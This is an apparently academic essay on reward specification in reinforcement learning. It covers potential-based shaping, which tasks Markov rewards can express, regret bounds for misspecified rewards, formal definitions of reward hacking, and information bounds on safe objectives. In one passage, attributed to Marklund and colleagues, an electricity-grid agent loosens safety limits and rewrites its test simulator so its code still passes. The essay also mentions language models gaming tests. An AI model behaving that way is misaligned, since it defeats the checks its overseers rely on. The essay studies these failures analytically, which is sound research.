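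Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay only for changes in potential. The extra reward for going from s to s′ by action a is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example γ is 1, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has potential 9. A step to the right still earns a bonus of 3, but a step to the left now loses 3, so going right and back again costs 2, just as it did before shaping. Every route from the first position to the goal gains exactly 9 from the bonuses, however much it wanders.

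The formula works because the potentials cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁), and so on. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains in the long run, so for every policy π

V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s),

where V′ is the value with shaping and V the value without it. The same holds without discounting if every run finishes in an end state with zero potential. All policies gain or lose the same amount from a given state, so their ranking and their regrets stay the same.

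M1 has the same flaw as the first bicycle bonus, because it rewards cleaning a square without penalising dirtying it. Suppose the designer keeps M2 as the measure but adds 3 points each time the agent cleans a dirty square. Cleaning both squares and stopping now scores 17 + 6 = 23, and the plan with three dumps scores 14 + 15 = 29. If the designer also deducts 3 points each time the agent dirties a clean square, the plan with the dumps drops to 20. The bonus is now potential-based, with Φ equal to three times the number of clean squares. To make the guarantee exact in a ten-step task, the designer must also subtract the remaining potential at the end, which takes 6 points from each plan and restores the original scores of 17 and 14.

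Such shaping can change only how an agent that already optimises perfectly breaks ties, but it can help an agent that is still learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, since the best achievable value is then zero from every state, which would make learning easy. Designers don't know that function in advance, so they estimate it. In one of the 1999 experiments, where moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, the estimate was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Other transformations also preserve the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

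### Tasks that no reward on states and actions expresses

Can a designer who knows what behaviour is acceptable always find a reward that produces it? *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by David Abel and colleagues, considers rewards that depend only on the current step and distinguishes three types of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is worse;
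- a partial ordering of policies, which might rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave others unranked;
- a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length), such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or just get to the halfway point in under twenty".

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each type, there are tasks no such reward can express. One counterexample with two states and two actions covers all three types. In it, the agent must take each action in exactly one state. For example, a robot might visit room A and then room B, and either vacuum or mop in each. Its owner wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, but doesn't mind which is which.

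Let v_A and m_A be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping in A, and v_B and m_B the rewards in B. The four possible returns are:

| In A | In B | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Mop | v_A + γm_B | Yes |
| Mop | Vacuum | m_A + γv_B | Yes |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | v_A + γv_B | No |
| Mop | Mop | m_A + γm_B | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to v_A + m_A + γ(v_B + m_B), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of rewards or discount factor can rank the policies this way.

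*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the general condition for a set of policies to be the optimal set under some reward. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, and the set must contain all the policies that choose from these lists, and no others. The robot's owner permits both actions in both rooms but objects to two of the combinations, so no reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. "Always go in the same direction" fails for the same reason on a grid, because a policy that goes left in some squares and up in others would have to be optimal too. A reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, since always playing rock would score just as well.

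Rewards also cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of reward, because they assume that a goal concerns what happens, and both policies lead to the same history. A designer could disagree because the agent might reach that state, but would then be thinking of a different environment.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets at each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task can also be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent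 will operate may have no suitable reward.

Adding memory solves the robot's problem. If the state in room B records what the robot did in room A, the owner can reward the robot for doing the other thing in B. The limit therefore comes from what the reward can depend on, which designers can often change.

### When a single number is enough

Abel and colleagues start from the behaviour a designer wants. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories and build on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

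Constructing such a function shows what the axioms do. Suppose the floor can end up with two, one or no clean squares, and the designer prefers more to fewer. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a consistent ranking of these outcomes and of all lotteries over them. We assign two clean squares a utility of 1 and none a utility of 0. Continuity guarantees a probability p at which the designer is indifferent between one clean square for certain and a lottery that gives two with probability p and none otherwise. The utility of one clean square is then p. Someone who values the squares equally has p = 0.5, and someone who hates a half-clean floor might have p = 0.2.

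Independence extends this to complicated lotteries. Since mixing in a third prospect never reverses a comparison, we can replace "one clean square" in any lottery with the equally good two-or-none lottery without changing how the original lottery compares with any other. Replacing every intermediate outcome this way reduces each lottery to one between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best outcome. The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, so the utilities are unique only up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

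These four axioms yield a utility for whole histories. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, allows a designer to build it from rewards that depend only on the latest step. If t is a step and h the history that follows it, Bowling and colleagues' theorem gives

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, discounts what follows. If γ(t) is always 1, this is a plain sum of rewards, as in M2. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a zero marks the end of an episode. The designer's preferences therefore determine the discount factor as well as the rewards.

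The robot owner's preferences satisfy the four older axioms, since we can give acceptable histories a utility of 1 and the others 0. But they violate the fifth, under which a first step has a discount factor of zero or more, so it can weaken or remove a preference about what comes next but cannot reverse it. The owner prefers mopping B to vacuuming it if the robot has vacuumed A, but prefers vacuuming B if the robot has mopped A.

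The theorem gives the conditions a goal must meet to be expressed as a single reward, but it does not establish whether people's goals meet them. Kahneman, Tversky and others have found in experiments that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues respond that stating a goal is different from pursuing it well. This response seems fair when the violations are mistakes, but less so when people would stand by the preferences behind them on reflection.

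### Risk, hard constraints and several objectives

Several objections to using a single number are of this kind. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) responds to a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. They claimed that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk, and they treated methods designed for several objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases.

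Whether they are right about risk depends on the kind of risk aversion. Suppose a designer's utility is the square root of the total points. The designer then prefers 1 point for certain, with a utility of 1, to an even chance of 3 points or none, with an expected utility of about 0.87. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But the first point adds 1 to utility and the second only about 0.41, so the reward for earning a point must depend on how many the agent already has. Including a running total in the state makes this possible.

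A penalty on variance causes more trouble. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer subtracts three times the variance from the mean. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward guarantees a total of 1, and scores 1. The agent must therefore remember the first reward to choose the second. Bowling and colleagues see this as a violation of the fifth axiom and again recommend adding the missing information to the state.

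However, that only repairs the choice of policy in this example. The variance penalty also violates independence. If each prospect has an even chance of being replaced by 2 points, the sure total of 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 2 and scores 0.75. The other prospect becomes a quarter chance of 1 and a three-quarter chance of 2 and scores about 1.19, so the ranking reverses. The original ranking was also odd, because the lower-ranked prospect never leaves the agent with less than the sure total of 1 and half the time leaves it with more. A designer who wants to avoid bad outcomes would do better with a utility function like the square root.

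Hard constraints violate independence too. Suppose a cleaner must make no more than ten minutes of noise on average, and has three programmes:

| Programme | Cleanliness | Minutes of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full power | 10 | 20 |
| Gentle | 2 | 10 |
| Off | 0 | 0 |

Under a limit on average noise, a cleaner's gentle programme is better than full power, which breaks the limit. If a coin toss decides whether the cleaner runs at all, the order reverses. The gentle programme then averages 1 point and five minutes of noise, while full power averages 5 points and ten minutes, which is allowed. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that such constrained objectives can fall outside their definition of a goal. Excluding these objectives protects the theorem but doesn't help an engineer who has been given a noise limit.

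The engineer could instead subtract points for each minute of noise. If the penalty is less than half a point per minute, it is best to run the cleaner at full power every time, and if it is more, it is best to leave the cleaner off. At exactly half a point, both score 0, as does every mixture of the two, so no penalty makes the coin flip uniquely best.

A limit on every run may be closer to what people mean by a hard constraint, and a large penalty can approximate it. With a penalty of 1,000 points, though, the agent will accept almost a 1 per cent chance of a breach to gain 10 points. An absolute ban, under which no gain justifies any chance of a breach, violates continuity. Instead of writing a ban into the reward, designers can remove the actions that could lead to a breach, provided they know which ones those are.

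When an agent has several objectives, the difficulty is deciding how to trade them off. Bowling and colleagues imagine a taxi between an airport and a university that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer can say how many minutes a given reduction in risk or energy use is worth, a weighted sum is enough. A designer who gives safety absolute priority violates continuity. Taken literally, this priority would keep the taxi in the garage, since every trip carries some risk, so I doubt many designers really want it.

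Someone may also have no view on how two goods compare, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* raises as an objection to completeness. This differs from indifference. If I am indifferent between two routes, I will take whichever becomes slightly cheaper, but if I cannot compare a safer route with a faster one, a small discount may not help me choose. One response is to give the agent a separate reward for each objective. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura that such rewards can express strictly more than a single number can, though doing so violates at least one of the axioms. But the agent still has to choose, and if one policy is safer and another faster, separate rewards don't determine which it will follow.

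## Errors in the stated measure

The dumping vacuum cleaner scored 5 out of a possible 17 under M2 because its designer wrote down M1, which is a poor substitute. Even when the stated reward is only slightly wrong, an agent that understands its world and maximises the stated return perfectly can lose a little or almost everything, depending on where the errors are.

### A small error everywhere

Let R be the intended reward and R̃ the stated one, and suppose that they never differ by more than e, whatever the state and action. With a discount factor of γ, the intended value V and the stated value Ṽ of any policy then differ by at most

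e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

Let π* be the best policy under the intended reward and π̂ the best under the stated one. The regret of π̂ splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − Ṽ(π*)] + [Ṽ(π*) − Ṽ(π̂)] + [Ṽ(π̂) − V(π̂)].

Each outer bracket is at most e/(1 − γ). The middle one is at most zero, because no policy has a higher stated value than π̂. So the regret is at most 2e/(1 − γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. An error of 0.01 in the stated reward then reduces the intended return by at most 2. To see that the loss can reach 2, suppose the agent must pick one of two rooms and stay there, and the intended reward is 0.51 per step in room A and 0.49 in room B. If the stated reward is 0.50 in both, the agent may pick B and lose 0.02 per step, a discounted total of 2.

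In the vacuum world, with ten steps and no discounting, the same argument gives a bound of 20e. M2 totals are whole numbers, so a regret below 1 must be zero. Any reward within 0.04 of M2 at every step therefore leads the agent to one of the best plans. M1 is much further from M2. M2 minus M1 ranges from −1, when the agent moves while both squares are dirty, to 2, when it waits while both are clean. Adding half a point to every M1 reward would reduce the largest gap to 1.5 without changing the agent's choices. The bound would then be 30, which is uninformative because the best and worst possible M2 totals are only 27 apart. We had to work out the plans to find the actual regret from using M1.

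### Accurate on average

The bound requires the error to be small in every state, including states that nobody has examined. Designers who learn a reward from people's ratings or choices can measure only the average error on examples like those in their data. This average can be tiny even if the reward is badly wrong in some states.

Suppose again that the agent must pick a room and stay there. Room A has an intended reward of 0.9 per step and room B has 0. The data contain 9,999 examples from A for every one from B, and the learned reward is exactly right for A but gives B a reward of 1. Its average error is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times smaller than the 0.01 considered above. A perfect optimiser still picks B, which has a stated return of 100 but an intended return of 0, so its regret is 90.

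We can adapt the bound to average errors if we know how well the data cover the agent's behaviour. Let ε be the average error over the data. Suppose that at every step, π* and π̂ are each at most K times as likely to be in any given situation as a random draw from the data. The expected error per step is then at most Kε for both policies, and the regret is at most 2Kε/(1 − γ). *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) derives regret bounds of this kind, which scale the distance between two rewards by a factor of K/(1 − γ).

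In the example, K is 10,000 because the agent spends all its time in a room that supplies one example in 10,000. The bound comes to 200, which is more than the agent could lose. Reducing it to 2 would require an average error of one in a million. If the data contained nothing from room B, no value of K would be large enough, and no average error, however small, would guarantee anything.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use a similar coverage argument for contextual bandits, in which an agent sees a context, such as a prompt, and takes one action that doesn't affect the next context. They ignore any error that is the same for every action in a context, because adding the same amount to every action's score doesn't change which action is best. Average error can therefore also exaggerate the danger. In tasks with many steps, however, an error that depends only on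 the state can change the best policy, because the agent's actions affect which states it reaches.

Optimisation worsens the effects of poor coverage, because an agent that searches for high stated rewards tends to find the places where the stated reward is too high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this in language models. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, and superficial features can dominate the scores of those outputs.

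A learned reward that produces good results with one agent may still fail with another. Much of the research on learning rewards trained an agent alongside the reward and then checked how well that agent performed. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, instead used learned rewards to train new agents from scratch, and found that the rewards could fail. One plausible explanation is that the rewards were learned from situations the original agent encountered, while a new agent behaves differently at first and encounters others.

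### When a stated measure cannot be hacked

Reward hacking means raising the stated score in ways that fail or harm the intended measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule it out altogether. They call two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are two policies π and π′ such that

V(π) > V(π′) but Ṽ(π) < Ṽ(π′).

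If no such pair exists, raising the stated return can never lower the intended one. This would protect the designer at every stage of training, not just once the agent has found the best policy.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward is a list of points for the three rooms, in that order.

| Intended | Stated | Hackable? | Pair that the stated reward puts in the wrong order |
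|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as they matter no more, taken together, than any single detail that stays in.

However, these answers assume that the robot either always or never cleans a given room. In the top row, suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, so its stated and intended values are both 0.6. Another policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so its stated value is 0.5 and its intended value is 1.5. The stated reward ranks the first policy higher even though the second has the higher intended value, so the pair of rewards is hackable after all.

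Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy improves the agent's value under one and worsens it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is easiest for agents that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value. Then some policy is the best under both, and another is the worst under both. By tossing a biased coin to choose between these two, the agent can achieve any value in between. Under the intended reward, any other policy π is therefore as good as a mixture that plays the best policy with some probability α, and under the stated reward it is as good as a mixture with probability β.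 If α were greater than β, a mixture with a probability between them would be worse than π under the intended reward but better under the stated one, so the rewards would be hackable. The same argument rules out α being smaller than β. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same way.

An agent without memory can't remember the result of a coin toss, so for these agents the proof uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the counts. If the set of policies leaves room for small adjustments in every direction, and two rewards don't rank the policies identically, some small adjustment raises one value and lowers the other. The same is true if we consider only policies close to the best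 stated score, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave this room.

For a finite set of policies, there is always a stated reward that ranks the policies differently from the intended one without being hackable or constant, provided that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. We can find it by gradually changing the intended reward into one that reverses some pair of policies, and stopping at the tie just before the first reversal. But the designer may have little choice about which policies to tie. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. For one ordering of these four, a reward can tie the worst two, but no reward can tie the middle two without making all four equal.

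These results concern whether a reversal exists, not how large it is. A stated reward that is within 0.01 of the intended one everywhere will usually be hackable, but by the same argument as before, with γ at 0.99 the two policies in any reversed pair differ by at most 2 points in intended value. The definition also counts policies with a low stated value and a high intended value, which the agent is unlikely to come across. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They suggest that later work could ignore reversals below some size, or weight them by how likely the agent is to encounter them in training.

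A hackable measure can still have the right optimum. In the bottom row of the table, cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards, so a perfect optimiser loses nothing. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability, but safety also depends on the size of the loss and on which policies the agent will reach. Their advice to test a trained policy before deploying it is sensible either way.

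The perfect optimiser in the bottom row was lucky to have time to clean every room. Suppose the kitchen takes as long to clean as the attic and the bedroom together, and the robot has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms. It then cleans the attic and the bedroom, which earns 2 stated points instead of 1, but only 2.5 intended points instead of 3.

### Attributes that compete for resources

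In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this kind of competition. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can be at the same time, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The stated measure depends on only some of the attributes. A robot gradually changes the world to raise the score on this measure until the score is as close as possible to its maximum.

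Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the stated measure is the sum of those two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

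| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Stated score | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The intended score rises at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. It peaks at 20, then falls below its starting value. The last step raises the stated score by 1 per cent but reduces the intended score by nearly 2 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the designer includes in the measure.

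Russell observed that optimisers often push variables left out of an objective to extreme values. In this model, if the world settles into a stable state, the robot will have pushed every omitted attribute to its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the objective, so the state would not yet be stable.

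The harm from leaving an attribute out of the stated measure depends on how far that attribute can fall. Suppose a cleaning robot trades off cleanliness c against quiet q, with both starting at zero and c + q ≤ 0. The stated measure is c alone, but the intended utility is −2⁻ᶜ − 2⁻ᑫ, which starts at −2 and makes each attribute matter more as it runs short. If quiet can fall only to −1, the robot ends with c = 1 and a utility of −2.5. If quiet can fall to −10, the utility drops to about −1,024. If the intended utility were c + q instead, the trade would do no harm, because each unit of cleanliness gained would make up for the unit of quiet lost.

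Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. For any utility u, however low, and any continuous, increasing measure that omits at least one attribute, the robot ends up with a utility of u or less if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, meaning that the utility gained from a given amount of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute increases.

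The proof of the main direction starts with the feasible states that have a utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest stated score. From that state, the robot can reduce an omitted attribute to raise one that the score includes. The new state has a higher stated score than any state with a utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. A robot that keeps raising the stated score eventually passes the highest score available at a utility of at least u, and its utility stays below u from then on.

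One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised its theorem as, roughly, the claim that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if some region of the state space is arbitrarily bad. Another concern in the reviews was how far the results apply to current real-world settings. In the recommender example, if diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, the system ends up 5.86 points below the optimum, a substantial but limited loss. To apply the theorem to a real system, we would need to know how low the omitted attributes can go and whether the system can push them there.

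One remedy in this model is for the robot to keep the omitted attributes fixed, so that every gain in a suitable stated score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because nobody has listed those attributes. Another remedy is for the designer to keep revising the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the recommender's starting state, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right attributes to raise at first. The four sensitivities become equal when every attribute reaches 5. If the designer stops the system there, utility is at its maximum of 20, but leaving the measure in place any longer lowers it.

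Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer who always puts the most sensitive attributes in the measure can guarantee improvement until the sensitivities even out. The proof assumes that the robot changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer checks it, lets the designer revise the measure, and doesn't waste resources, so it reduces diversity only to gain something that counts. Without that last assumption, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

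### How many bits a safe measure needs

A designer might try to avoid these problems with a more detailed measure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much detail is necessary. In their model, the intended reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a stated reward r̂, and the agent, which knows its environment, chooses the policy with the highest expected stated reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, so Marklund et al. call such objectives consequentialist.

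The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures the designer's input as the number of bits that the stated reward r̂ conveys about the intended reward r*. A message of k bits can convey at most k bits of information, so if the designer learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of outcomes, each choice contributes at most one bit.

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. The designer doesn't know the environment, so the theorem uses expected attainability, the average over all the environments the agent might face. If the agent can achieve an outcome with certainty in one environment in a million, and never in the others, the outcome's expected attainability is one in a million.

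Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected intended reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the intended reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm.
- The primordial value, V̄, is the expected intended reward if the agent knows the environment but maximises the best reward function that someone could choose without any information. A highly capable robot with such a goal might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. The standard deviation of the intended reward in this case is σ̄.

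Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is at least zero, and expect it to be far below V₀. They choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and call performance below it catastrophic. Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, and whose stated reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes, much as language models have gamed tests. The designer could fix each problem after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible problems to list in advance.

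Their Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected intended reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with the given probabilities:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose that V† is 0.5 and the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. Then D is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), which is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If every choice between a pair of outcomes conveys a full bit, this would take about 4 million choices, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

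| Highest expected attainability | Minimum information | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4 million bits | 0.5 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 4 billion bits | 0.5 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | 0.5 terabytes |
| One in a quadrillion | 4 quadrillion bits | 500 terabytes |

The bound therefore becomes prohibitive only when attainability is far below one in a million. The baseline term matters much less, since reducing it a thousandfold, to one in a million, raises D only from about 4 bits to about 9.

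A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and one in a million is attainable. We can picture the outcomes as divided at random into a million groups, only one of which is attainable. The designer has to write the stated reward without knowing which group that is, but the agent will know, and will pick the outcome in that group with the highest stated reward. For the agent to pick a safe outcome half the time, the highest-reward outcome must be safe in about half of the million groups, on average.

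Finding a one-in-a-thousand outcome takes about 10 bits. The designer needs to succeed in only half of the million groups, so the average falls to about 5 bits per group. Because any half will do, the designer saves about one more bit per group, leaving about 4. Marklund and colleagues describe this as a contingency plan, since the designer must identify enough safe outcomes for one of them to be attainable.

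They suggest that the requirement would be far larger for a coding agent. An outcome would be a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits in the theorem is the number needed to identify a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each record is. If one record in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits. It would take a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, only if about one record in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. Perhaps safe records are that rare, since almost every conceivable record is gibberish. But gibberish is also mostly unattainable, which conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the intended reward is independent of what the agent can attain.

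### Independent rewards and similar outcomes

Theorem 1 also assumes that the intended rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent and follow the same distribution. Learning that one blackout is bad would then give no information about whether a blackout that starts a second later is also bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The assumption can make the bound enormous for trivial reasons. Suppose the outcome includes the results of 100 coin tosses that the agent can't influence. Then no outcome has an attainability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and with the numbers above, the bound is about 5 × 10³⁰ bits. A designer who doesn't care about the coins should not have to supply any of these bits.

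Theorem 2 allows for some generalisation by dividing the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same intended reward, so an agent that knows the reward of one knows the reward of the others. The rewards of different cells are still independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the highest expected attainability of any cell, which is the probability that a capable agent could end up somewhere in that cell. Outcomes that differ only in their coin tosses can share a cell, so the coins no longer inflate the bound.

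Marklund and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. They consider environments without chance, where the agent either can or cannot attain a given outcome, and suppose that the outcomes in a cell are all attainable or all unattainable. For example, if no drug can cure a disease, every outcome in which a drug cures it is unattainable. A cell is then no more attainable than a single outcome in it, and the bound stays as high as before.

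The bound depends on this supposition. Suppose instead that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others, and that each cell contains ten million outcomes. The chance that at least one outcome in a given cell is attainable is then about 99.995 per cent, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to 4. Real environments presumably lie in between. There are many ways to clean a floor, and if one is impossible another will usually work. There may be far fewer ways to cure a disease, and they may all depend on the same biological facts. The theorem doesn't establish which of these cases is more typical, so it can't show by itself that safe objectives are out of reach.

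The model also assumes that the stated reward contains no information about the environment beyond what the intended reward reveals. In the example with a million groups, a designer who knew which group was attainable would need about 4 bits instead of 4 million. Real designers often collect ratings of things an agent has actually done, so their data contain some information about what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer should be able to do better by updating the stated reward as the agent works, but they leave the question of when this prevents catastrophe to future research.

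Even if all the assumptions hold, Theorem 1 gives only a minimum. A designer could supply far more than 4 million bits and still have an unsafe measure if the bits were about the wrong outcomes.

### Limited capability

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers agents that don't optimise fully. The agent starts from P₀, a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and then chooses a distribution P over policies that maximises

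λ × (expected stated reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

Here KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the agent for moving away from P₀, and λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent keeps P₀ and earns the contemporary value. As λ increases, the agent gives more weight to policies with high stated rewards.

The theorem applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies turn out to differ in intended value. Then, however few bits the designer can supply, some stated reward within that limit and some positive λ give the agent a higher expected intended reward than V₀.

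To prove this, Marklund and colleagues multiply the intended reward by a small number η and add random noise. A small enough η brings the information below any budget. They show that as λ increases from zero, the agent's expected intended reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in intended value among the starting policies. With two starting policies, one worth 0 and one worth 1, the variance is 1/4 and the rate is η/4. The noise favours neither policy on average, so the small amount of real information shifts the agent towards the better one.

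The theorem establishes only that a suitable stated reward and λ exist. It provides no method for finding them, and the improvement may be very small. The noise in the proof is unrelated to the intended reward and averages zero for every outcome. If a learned reward consistently overrates long answers, its error on those answers doesn't average zero, and even slight optimisation pressure may make the agent's answers longer without making them better.

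## Errors in the agent's model of the world

An agent can have the right measure and still choose badly because its world model is wrong. The model-based vacuum cleaner lost 5 points when dirt fell on a square it had recorded as clean. Even a slight error in the model can greatly lower the score of an agent that plans far ahead, because one wrong prediction affects every prediction that follows it.

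### The simulation lemma

The standard bound on this loss is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning* to establish how accurately an algorithm that learns by acting must estimate its environment to predict a policy's return. In their version, every reward and transition probability must be correct to within a margin of order (ε/(NTG))², where ε is the tolerated error in the return, N is the number of states, T is the number of steps, and G is the largest possible return over those steps.

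Later versions add up the errors over all possible next states, which removes N from the formula. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern form for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the reward for any state and action. To find ε_T, take a state and an action, add up the absolute differences between the model's probability and the true probability of each next state, and use the largest such total. For any policy, the value predicted by the model then differs from the true value by at most

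ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The first term is the bound derived earlier for errors in the stated reward, which grows in proportion to the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The second term grows with the square of the horizon. If the model predicts the wrong next state, the agent may expect the best possible future and get the worst, and the values of these can differ by up to 1/(1 − γ). This can happen at every step, so the horizon enters the formula twice. The 2 in the denominator is there because ε_T counts misplaced probability twice, once for the next state that loses it and once for the one that gains it. For example, if an event is sure to happen and the model gives it a probability of 0.9995, only 0.0005 of the probability is misplaced, but ε_T is 0.001.

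When γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the second term is 4,950 × ε_T. The last column of the table shows an improved bound from Lobel and Parr.

| ε_T | Probability misplaced per step | Standard bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 2,000 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 200 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

By comparison, an error of 0.001 in every reward changes a policy's value by at most 0.1. When ε_T is 0.02, the standard bound rules out almost nothing, because no two values can differ by more than 100.

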